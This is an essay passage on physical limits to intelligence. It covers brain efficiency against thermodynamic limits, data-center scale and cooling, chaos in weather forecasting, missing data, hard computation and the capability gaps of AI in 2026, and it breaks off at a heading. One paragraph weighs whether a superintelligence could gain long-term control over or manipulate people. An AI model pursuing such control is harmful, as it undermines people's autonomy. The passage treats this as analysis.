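A FLOP on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so the computer erases at least 8 bits unless it keeps a copy of an input. At 8 bits per FLOP, 20 watts could power at most 9 × 10^20 FLOPs per second. Existing designs for multiplying circuits erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 per second. Real chips erase even more, roughly one bit every time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier can contain 3,000 transistors. But some hard calculations need not erase anything. Splitting a number into its two prime factors takes many FLOPs but loses no information, because multiplying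 the factors gives the number back.

The Landauer limit caps how many bits a brain can erase, but it doesn't directly cap how many FLOPs a computer would need to replace the brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing an old bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but only if the old bridge is made of brick. He still thinks more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely to be necessary, mainly because the brain's known parts use so much energy. For example, a typical spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times *k*_B*T*.

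Estimates of how close the brain is to the Landauer limit depend heavily on the assumed FLOP/s and the number of bits erased per FLOP. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and counts 128 erased bits per FLOP, which would release at least 2.37 watts. It attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, and concludes that the brain is within a factor of 1.26 of the limit. With 10^15 FLOP/s in the same formula, the factor is about 8,000. If each FLOP also erases only one bit, the factor is about a million.

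### The limits for a kilogram of matter

The Landauer limit concerns energy that turns into heat, while two other limits, much further from being reached, concern the energy that matter contains. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the quantum rule that links energy to frequency, *E* = *hf*, where *h* is Planck's constant. He concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10^50, bits per second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem that a system with energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to move from one state to a clearly different one. His limit for a kilogram is therefore four times Bremermann's, about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

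That is more than 35 powers of ten above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. To reach the limit, an engineer would have to turn the whole kilogram into energy that takes part in the computation, about 9 × 10^16 joules, or roughly what a 20-megaton bomb releases. The computer would have to contain that energy and correct its own errors. Lloyd wrote that the memory of such a machine, packed into one liter, "looks like a thermonuclear explosion." In ordinary matter, nearly all of this energy stays in the mass of the atomic nuclei and does no computing. The two limits show that no finite machine can compute infinitely fast, but they are too high to help judge what a machine made of solid parts could do.

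### Yudkowsky and Cannell on the brain's efficiency

In late 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that a brain uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires at body temperature. He reasoned that neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. Merkle's calculation gives some support to this order of magnitude, since recharging the membrane at a single gap takes 1.7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

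The programmer Jacob Cannell quotes and rejects this passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). His analysis, *Brain Efficiency*, puts the brain within roughly a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He argues that three energy requirements make the Landauer limit far too low a target.

Practical switches need more energy than the Landauer limit partly because they must be reliable. At 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer limit, thermal noise gives a switch the wrong value 49 percent of the time. According to Cannell's figures, errors fall to 1 percent at 0.1 electronvolts, and dependable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the limit.

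Wiring also uses energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each a nanometer long, and counts one unit of switching energy for every bit that crosses a tile. The brain has about a billion meters of wiring. If each wire carries 10 bits per second and each bit uses 1 electronvolt per tile, the signals alone would take about a watt.

The last is precision. Cannell argues that a synapse does something like multiplying two numbers, which it represents as amounts of electric charge. A count of *N* randomly moving particles varies by about √*N*, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and gets thousands of electronvolts per multiplication, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

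*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes all three. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and must lose only the Landauer minimum. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with quantities of charge, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has a thermodynamic minimum below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

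These replies are right about thermodynamics, but they rely on machines that recover their energy, which ordinary chips don't do. An 8-bit multiplier with 3,000 transistors, each using 1 electronvolt, would use 3,000 electronvolts, about as much as Cannell's synapse. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can build circuits that recover energy. Cannell replied that almost nobody is working on this. He also accepted that he should describe his result as being about "limits for conventional computation," a much weaker claim than the one his critics had read.

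*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the results of a contest that Cannell and two others paid for to check his analysis. His model of wires fared worst. Ege Erdil suggested testing it on an ordinary cable, and another contestant did the calculation for 100 meters of stiff coaxial cable. If 1 watt goes in, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per bit per millimeter, far below Cannell's lower bound of about 10. Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected to modeling a wire as a chain of tiles that copy a bit from one to the next, because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimeter long rises almost simultaneously from end to end. The organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

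The cable disproves a law of physics that Cannell proposed, but it is too bulky to use inside a skull. It is over two centimeters thick, and a billion meters of it would fill more than a hundred Olympic swimming pools. Wires on real chips lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter for engineering reasons, so Cannell's figure describes current practice fairly well.

Both sides can be partly right, because evolution can make a brain as efficient as warm, wet cells allow and still leave it far from the best that physics allows. Carlsmith consulted two physicists whose views fit this explanation. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution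 has highly optimized the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of it, but he expects the machinery behind a single spike to be very far from the theoretical limit.

### Chips and brains in 2026

NVIDIA's B200, one of the Blackwell chips in wide use in 2026, is rated at 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP/s and draws about 1,000 watts, which gives 4.5 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could eventually reach about 5 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, uses that estimate to work out how far computing could grow. The table compares these figures with a 20-watt brain.

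| System | FLOPs per joule |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100, the chip Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Brain, if 10^13 FLOP/s matches it | 5 × 10^11 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Brain, if 10^15 FLOP/s matches it | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, if 10^17 FLOP/s matches it | 5 × 10^15 |
| Estimated ceiling for conventional chips | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer limit at body temperature, 8 erasures per FLOP | 4 × 10^19 |

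On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about 11 times as efficient as the B200, and conventional chips could one day be 100 times as efficient as the brain. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is as efficient as such chips could ever be, and Cannell is right about them. If 10^13 is enough, the B200 is already more efficient than the brain. The limit on the chips' efficiency is also uncertain, and *GATE* gives a plausible range of 1.6 × 10^14 to 10^17.

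Rated speed also makes the chip look better than it is, because it leaves out most of the work of moving data. A brain stores its memories in the synapses that use them, whereas a graphics chip keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory a few centimeters away. Cannell calculates that fetching a brain's worth of weights 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power a whole brain uses. Copies run in a large batch can share the fetches, so each of 1,000 copies would need 300 watts for fetching, but a single copy running alone would still need the full 300 kilowatts.

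### A machine can be larger

Efficiency limits what a machine can do with 20 watts, but engineers can give it more power. In reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader wrote that a superintelligence could make "a brain the size of a factory." Another pointed out that birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets fly faster and carry passengers.

A data center that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. If all that power went to B200 chips, they would perform 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, enough to match 4.5 million brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, 45,000 on his high one or 450 million on his low one. Cooling, networks and idle time would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half or more, but even the smallest would remain in the thousands.

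An inefficient machine could still be inexpensive to run. If a machine as capable as a person used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cannell does not really dispute this. He accepts that energy will not be the tightest constraint on early human-level AI, though he expects it to make up a growing share of the cost. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more intelligent within days, mostly on the hardware it already has. An efficient brain would make that less likely because the AI would soon need more chips, and Cannell noted in 2023 that NVIDIA was not yet making a million of its best chips a year. His argument is about how quickly AI could improve, so it doesn't limit what a larger machine could eventually do.

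The weak point in the reply is that computing power is not the same as intelligence. South Korea has about 50 million brains, but people don't call it a superintelligence. The parts of a data center can share far more information than people can, but we can't tell from its energy use how much better one large mind would predict and steer than a country of human minds.

The amount of heat a planet can shed limits how much computing it can support. *GATE* caps the energy used for computing at 1 percent of what the Earth radiates into space. At the estimated efficiency ceiling for conventional chips, this would allow 2 × 10^38 FLOPs per year, enough to match about 800,000 brains for every person now alive. If the energy came from reactors instead of sunlight that the Earth already absorbs, the extra heat would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute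 temperature, so radiating 1 percent more power requires a temperature increase of only about 0.25 percent.

### What size costs in delay and heat

Delays between a machine's parts would become a problem as it grew, long before heat from computers warmed the planet. In the brain's fastest fibers, a pulse travels about 10 centimeters in a millisecond, the shortest time in which a neuron can fire again. Cannell points out that an electrical signal in a computer also travels up to about 10 centimeters in one clock cycle at a gigahertz. A brain or computer much larger than that has to work without keeping all its parts synchronized.

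Light in an optical fiber takes 5 microseconds to cross a data center one kilometer wide. A one-gigahertz chip completes 5,000 cycles in that time, but the delay is tiny compared with those in a brain. A fast nerve signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to travel the 15 centimeters from one end of a brain to the other, and light in a fiber covers 300 kilometers in that time. A machine 300 kilometers wide that thought at human speed would therefore have no more delay than a brain. If it thought 10,000 times as fast, it would have to fit within 30 meters to keep the delay as short relative to its speed of thought. Designers can get around this limit by dividing a machine into fast clusters that exchange only short messages, but such a machine works more like an organization than a single mind.

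Packing the machine into a smaller space concentrates its heat. Cannell estimates that a machine with a brain's circuits would give off 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. At the highest speed, a brain-sized machine would give off enough heat to boil away about four liters of water per second. He suggests that heat also explains why the brain isn't smaller. Physics might allow a brain a tenth as wide, but all of its heat would have to escape through a hundredth of the surface area.

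Spreading the machine out makes cooling easier, provided the coolant can reach every part. Doubling every dimension of a solid block of processors would give it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so engineers arrange thin chips with air or liquid flowing between them. Carrying away a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about 24 cubic meters per second. A one-gigawatt nuclear power station already gets rid of about two gigawatts of waste heat. The hardest machine to build would be one that is both very fast and very powerful, because it would have to be compact for speed but spread out for cooling.

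### Bits per joule for learning and for control

FLOPs per joule measure how efficiently a machine does arithmetic, but greater efficiency may not make it more intelligent. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) divides a system's power by its weighted score on a set of tasks, and derives a minimum for this ratio from the Landauer limit. The derivation assumes that a system's intelligence can grow only in proportion to the number of bits it erases. Perrier defends this assumption by arguing that planning means merging and discarding imagined futures, but says it is unclear how far the approach generalizes.

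Perrier's single number also combines the energy used to understand the world with the energy used to act on it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) measures these separately, which roughly matches the division between prediction and steering.

Their measure of learning is the number of new bits an agent stores about the structure of its environment, divided by the energy it uses. They write the numerator as *I*(*W*_post; *Z* | *W*_pre), where *Z* is the hidden structure, *W*_pre and *W*_post are the agent's internal states before and after the experience, and *I* is the information the new state carries about *Z* beyond what the old state carried. Suppose a robot is in one of 1,024 equally likely mazes. If it explores until it knows which one, it gains 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, and if it used 5 joules, it scores 2 bits per joule. Memorizing random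 scratches on the walls would not add to the numerator, because they carry no information about which maze it is in.

Their measure of control uses *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can pass to its later sensor readings. If the robot can reliably put itself in any of 16 distinguishable rooms, its empowerment is 4 bits, and if this takes 8 joules on average, it scores half a bit per joule. A robot whose wheels spin without moving it scores zero. Empowerment measures the options an agent has, regardless of its goals, so a robot that could reach every room would score well even if it always chose the wrong one.

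At room temperature, the Landauer limit gives a benchmark of 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi derive it for learning under stated assumptions, but offer it only as a plausible yardstick for control. Even for learning, it holds only if the calculation counts everything the agent uses up. An agent given an endless supply of blank memory could copy facts into it reversibly, with almost no heat, and would appear to beat the limit if the calculation left out the energy used to blank the memory. The copying would have to be extremely slow, so they recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule.

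Nobody knows the full hidden structure of the world that a language model learns about, so an improvement in prediction serves as a substitute. For example, two models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion weights, trained on the same text. The larger one needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test, which adds up to 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Its training took about 4.4 billion joules more, so the improvement was roughly 0.1 bits per extra joule.

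This is more than 21 powers of ten below the benchmark, but the exact gap means little because the test length of a billion tokens is arbitrary. A test a thousand times as long would have raised the score to 100 bits per joule without any change in the models. Comparing a model with a person would require the same test and the same rules for counting energy, including whether to count the food a child eats while learning to read.

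## Limits that bind any predictor or planner

More energy and faster chips allow more thinking, but no amount of thinking solves every problem. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson ask what a mind bound by the laws of physics would be unable to do, even with as much memory and computing power as anyone could want. Anything that mind cannot do, no weaker mind can do either, including any superintelligence that people could build.

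One critic of the essay replied that machines could be far from omniscient and still be far ahead of people. An example would be an AI that imitated ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times as fast as normal. So we also need to know how close people already are to each limit.

### Chaos

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in what we know about it grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, that the first temperature reading is off by 0.1°C, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2°C. That takes five doublings, or ten days. If the instruments were a million times more accurate, it would take about 20 more doublings (2^20 is roughly a million), so the forecast would last about 40 days longer. Another 40 days would require another millionfold improvement. Forecasting the weather on a particular day a year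 ahead would require instruments more than 10^53 times more accurate than the original ones.

Better reasoning can correct mistakes in the equations and extract more from each measurement, but it can't reduce the initial error to zero. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which can quickly ruin a forecast. In a pinball machine where each bounce multiplied the error in the ball's position by ten, an error of 10^−10 meters, about the width of an atom, would grow to a centimeter in eight bounces.

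Forecasters can still predict a lot about a chaotic system. Nobody can say how warm Chicago will be on a particular afternoon next July, but that afternoon will almost certainly be warmer than one in January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But sometimes even the statistics are unpredictable, because they drift chaotically or the system can settle into several kinds of behavior.

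### Whether the weather has a fixed horizon

The 40-day calculation assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate, but in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. The small errors spread to larger scales until they spoil the forecast for the whole storm.

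Palmer imagines a computer model that forecasts storms accurately for seven days. Halving the width of its grid cells leaves smaller errors that grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However many times the cells are halved, the total stays below 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. If the cells were 10 kilometers wide at the start, as in today's best global models, 23 halvings would shrink them to about a millimeter, and the last halving would add less than a tenth of a second to the forecast.

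A simpler example shows why better measurements stop helping. Suppose that an error half as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Every error then grows by the same amount each day, say one unit. If an error of ten units ruins a forecast, an initial error of one unit allows nine days, and one of a thousandth of a unit allows just under ten. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes a mechanism of this kind for the weather and cites estimates of the forecasting limit that range from 7 to about 14 days.

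Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere works this way. Palmer linked the question to the Navier–Stokes problem, which was still open when he wrote. The 2026 proofs that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds don't settle the question for the atmosphere, because they concern specially constructed flows rather than ordinary weather. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors at the largest scales may often be what limits forecasts of medium-sized weather systems. If so, better measurements of large-scale weather could still help a good deal.

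Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Working in hindsight, they started a forecast from a standard reconstruction of past weather, compared it with what happened next, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the changes cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent, and always by at least 77 percent. In 61 cases they extended the method to 32 days. These forecasts stayed practically useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the typical errors in such reconstructions.

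Forecasters can't use this method, because finding the right starting conditions this way requires knowing the weather that followed. The result would still show that the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead if the changes had corrected errors in the starting conditions, but they may instead have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim ran a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same altered conditions, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast.

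AI models may also be unsuitable for this test. Palmer describes an experiment in which two researchers made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. Physics-based models then showed the rapid growth of small-scale errors that Lorenz described, but Pangu-Weather did not. Vonich and Hakim answer that this growth may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, in which case the AI models are missing little.

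Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes their 30-day result less convincing. They kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by changing the starting conditions. A large improvement therefore can't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also helped Pangu-Weather, those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent. They now say they are less sure that their earlier result is evidence of a longer limit.

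The horizon for predicting day-to-day weather may be two weeks or more than four, but none of this work suggests that it could be a year. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days. If Lorenz's two-week estimate is right, a perfect forecaster could extend that range by only a few days.

### Missing data

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe a different limit, which comes from missing data. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and learns what happened to 700 of them, of whom 420 recovered. The overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 42 percent, if none of the other 300 recovered, to 72 percent, if all of them did. This 30-point range equals the share of patients whose outcomes are missing, so treating a million patients would not narrow it if the hospital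 still lost track of 30 percent of them.

The hospital can narrow the range by making assumptions. If the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, the answer is exactly 60 percent. If their rate was within 10 points of the others', the answer is between 57 and 63 percent. But some patients may have stopped answering because they died. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

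Large gaps like this are common. About a third of the households in the main US employment survey did not respond in July 2025, and US election polls often get answers from fewer than 2 percent of the people they try to reach. Without assumptions about the people who did not answer, such a poll leaves a candidate's support uncertain by more than 98 percentage points.

Some data are missing because nobody could ever collect them. If a patient takes drug A, nobody can observe what would have happened on drug B. Suppose doctors gave A to half of their patients, of whom 80 percent recovered, and B to the other half, of whom 60 percent recovered. If everyone had taken A, between 40 and 90 percent would have recovered, depending on how the B patients would have responded to it. If everyone had taken B, the range would be 30 to 80 percent. So A could be anywhere from 60 percentage points better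 than B to 40 points worse. If the doctors had assigned the drugs at random to many patients, and none had dropped out, they could conclude that A was about 20 points better, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take the drug.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current kind of AI will handle missing data better than people do. Their view is most convincing for a machine that only collects more data of the same kind. But they also suggest that intelligence might be the ability to judge which possibilities are realistic, and a well-informed machine could be better at that than any person. It might have information about what usually happens to patients who stop answering. It could also search death records for the missing patients or arrange a randomized trial. These steps would narrow the range by adding information that no amount of thought about the original 700 records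 could supply.

### Hard computation

Sometimes a problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but finding the solution takes too long. A standard example is *3-SAT*, which asks whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition offers three options, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays home." Anyone can quickly check a proposed guest list, but with *n* possible guests there are 2^*n* lists, so each additional guest doubles the time needed to try them all. Seth Lloyd calculated that physics limits a one-kilogram computer to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. If a computer running at that limit had tested one list per operation since the Big Bang, it could have tried every list for only about 227 guests.

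*P versus NP* is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question is open, though most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than 50 years of effort, the best methods for 3-SAT and similar problems were, in the worst case, barely better than trying every possibility.

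Many researchers therefore assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If it grew like √*n*, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000, which is far fewer but still about 10^30. The refutation therefore leaves P versus NP open and doesn't necessarily make large problems practical. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, but researchers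 now need new arguments to show it.

In November 2026 OpenAI proved a limit on how fast two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers can be multiplied. The schoolbook method takes about *n*^3 operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 and proved that no method can have a lower one. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the new method takes about 10^9 operations instead of 10^12, ignoring constant factors. A superintelligence could not lower the exponent to 2, because the proof also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. A conjecture gives no such guarantee, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed.

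Even a proved bound can leave a planner a lot of freedom. The bound on multiplication applies to the number of operations, which many chips can carry out at the same time. It also applies to methods that work for all tables, but many tables in practice are mostly zeros and take much less work. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, but Stockfish beats every human player on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve problems like 3-SAT with huge numbers of variables, because real designs have structure that the worst cases lack. Computational difficulty is a more serious obstacle when someone has made a problem hard on purpose, as in cryptography, or when only the exact best answer is acceptable.

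### Tasks that people already do perfectly

A tic-tac-toe board can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every game. A careful child can learn never to lose, and within the rules, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Checkers is far more complicated, but Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that it is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. The champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in about four decades, so even a perfect player could not have improved much on his record.

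In a solved game, a better player can still gain against opponents who make mistakes. If two moves both guarantee at least a draw, the better choice is the one more likely to confuse the opponent. How far a player can exceed human performance therefore depends on the opponent.

### Steering without long-range prediction

Several critics objected that Heninger and Johnson's essay concentrated on prediction. One pointed out that people also deal with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the player can control it. The player doesn't need to know where the ball will be after eight bounces, because the player will have chances to correct its path before then.

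Engineers call this *feedback control*. Suppose a drone's distance from its intended path doubles every second unless the drone corrects its course. An error of one millimeter would grow to more than a kilometer in 20 seconds. Now suppose the drone measures its position once a second, to within a millimeter, and cancels the error it finds. At most one millimeter remains, which grows to two by the next correction. The drone can stay within two millimeters of its path indefinitely, although it never predicts more than a second ahead.

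Feedback works only if the corrections come soon enough. If the drone's measurements were ten seconds old, a one-millimeter error could grow to about a meter before the drone responded. A machine that thinks and acts faster can therefore control things that a slower one can't. The controller also has to stay connected because, as one commenter noted, a chaotic system soon departs from its intended course once contact ends.

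Another commenter argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a huge effect later. That is true if the steerer can predict the effect, which is possible only within the forecast horizon. To steer the system for longer than that, it has to keep measuring and pushing. Other agents may also push back, and if they react faster, they can cancel a more intelligent opponent's efforts.

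The same dispute arises over controlling people. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. A critic answered that ordinary manipulators already succeed without superhuman intelligence. A swindler needs to know only that enough people will believe the story, not exactly what each of them will think. Another commenter found some comfort in the idea that such influence might need constant renewal, since a person could then recover by going on a nature retreat. Unpredictability therefore protects people better against exact, lasting control than against crude or continual influence.

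*Robust plans*, which work acceptably across many possible futures, also reduce the need for prediction. An engineer can design a bridge to survive the strongest likely storm without knowing when it will come. Palmer describes relief agencies that send supplies ahead of a possible disaster if its forecast probability passes a threshold. If sending supplies costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage in a disaster, an agency should send them whenever the probability is above 10 percent.

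Robust planning can also help with missing data. In the example of the two drugs, the recovery rate with A could be anywhere from 40 points lower than with B to 60 points higher. Giving everyone A could therefore lower the recovery rate by 40 points compared with the better choice, and giving everyone B could lower it by 60. If doctors gave 60 percent of patients A and 40 percent B, the loss would be at most 24 points, whichever drug was better. Dominitz and Manski include this rule of minimizing the worst possible loss, called *minimax regret*, among several reasonable ways to choose under uncertainty. If the doctors chose at random who got which drug, they would also learn which one worked better.

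A planner can sometimes change the world so that it has less to predict. A farmer who can't forecast next summer's rain can build a reservoir, or grow vegetables in a greenhouse and set the temperature. A pinball player can catch the ball on a raised flipper and start the next shot from a known position. Options like these cost money or require control over the surroundings, so a machine with more resources could rely less on forecasts. These options wouldn't help it predict events it doesn't control, such as whether it will rain in Paris a year from now.

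### How much room each field leaves

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses research on human experts to judge how much better than people a machine could become. Weather forecasters and chess masters perform well because they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do worse. An analyst's cases may have little in common, and sometimes nobody finds out whether the judgment was correct. Experts also need what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call a "high-validity" field, where the available clues have a stable relationship with what happens next.

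A field's validity can change as forecasters improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and Sotala expects that a more capable mind could find usable patterns in other fields that now seem unpredictable, such as the behavior of individual people. Programs could already judge someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than a friend could.

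Machines might also become better at simulating how events could unfold. Sotala points to the tournament that identified the superforecasters to show how much this can help. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away, although they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. Since both groups had similar information, the other participants were evidently limited by their own skill.

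Sotala also cites a finding that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. He concludes that the limits on prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. His evidence is stronger for forecasts months ahead than years ahead. Tetlock found that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts fell toward chance at three to five years, and nobody knows how much of that decline comes from chaos and how much from poor methods.

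Forecasters may be able to predict the consequences of some surprises they could not have predicted. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee events like the September 11 attacks, but Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner argue that superforecasters could have answered many of the questions that followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

Because of these differences between fields, a definition of superintelligence needs exceptions, such as Yudkowsky's "optimal" grade or the phrase "nearly all." For example, no machine could be far better than people at predicting which days it will rain in a distant year. The exceptions matter more for prediction than for steering, because a planner can often replace a long forecast with several short ones.

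A predictor can also achieve good results overall even when the accuracy of each prediction has a low limit. Suppose a gambler has a 52 percent chance of winning each even-money bet, and no possible mind could do better. The gambler's chance of being ahead is 52 percent after one bet, but over 99.99 percent after 10,000 independent bets of the same size.

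## How long the remaining gaps may last

Chaos, missing data and hard computation limit people as well as machines, so they can't explain why people still do some tasks better. When the best humans outdo the best machines at a task, their success proves that physics allows that level of performance. The gap must come from the machines' design, training or equipment, all of which people can change.

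Even if physics allows a gap to be closed, we don't know how long people will take to find a design that works, or whether they will choose to build it. The Romans had wheels, wood, iron and good roads, and physics allowed bicycles then as now, but nobody built a two-wheeler that the rider could steer until about 1817. To estimate a date, we need evidence about how fast particular gaps are closing and what could speed up or slow down the work.

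### The gaps in late 2026

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls the leading AI models *jagged* because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In late 2026, people were still better than AI at learning on the job, learning from few examples, running long projects without supervision, original research and physical work.

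A new employee usually remembers her mistakes and gradually learns how the office works, but most AI models keep the same weights once their training ends. In July 2025, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave limited *episodic memory*, the memory of particular past events, as one reason chatbots seemed duller than people. Developers have since narrowed this gap by having agents save notes and look them up later, which works well for facts but less well for skills. Genewein and colleagues still list learning after training, handling very long texts and planning reliably among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

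Models also need far more examples than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. A model trained on ten trillion words has processed about 45,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a child also learns by looking and touching, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A model can also learn a simple pattern from two or three examples in a prompt. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed in 2025 that GPT-5 relied on a huge number of shallow patterns where a child would use fewer, deeper ones. If so, the gap matters most where examples are rare, as with a new disease or a negotiation unlike any before it.

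The gap in physical work is the hardest to put a date on. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about robots out of their report. The internet holds trillions of words but very few records of what a plumber's hands feel behind a sink. The roboticist Hans Moravec said in the 1980s that it is easier to make machines match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A machine could work around this gap by hiring people, but then it could act only as fast as they do.

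### How long a task AI agents can finish

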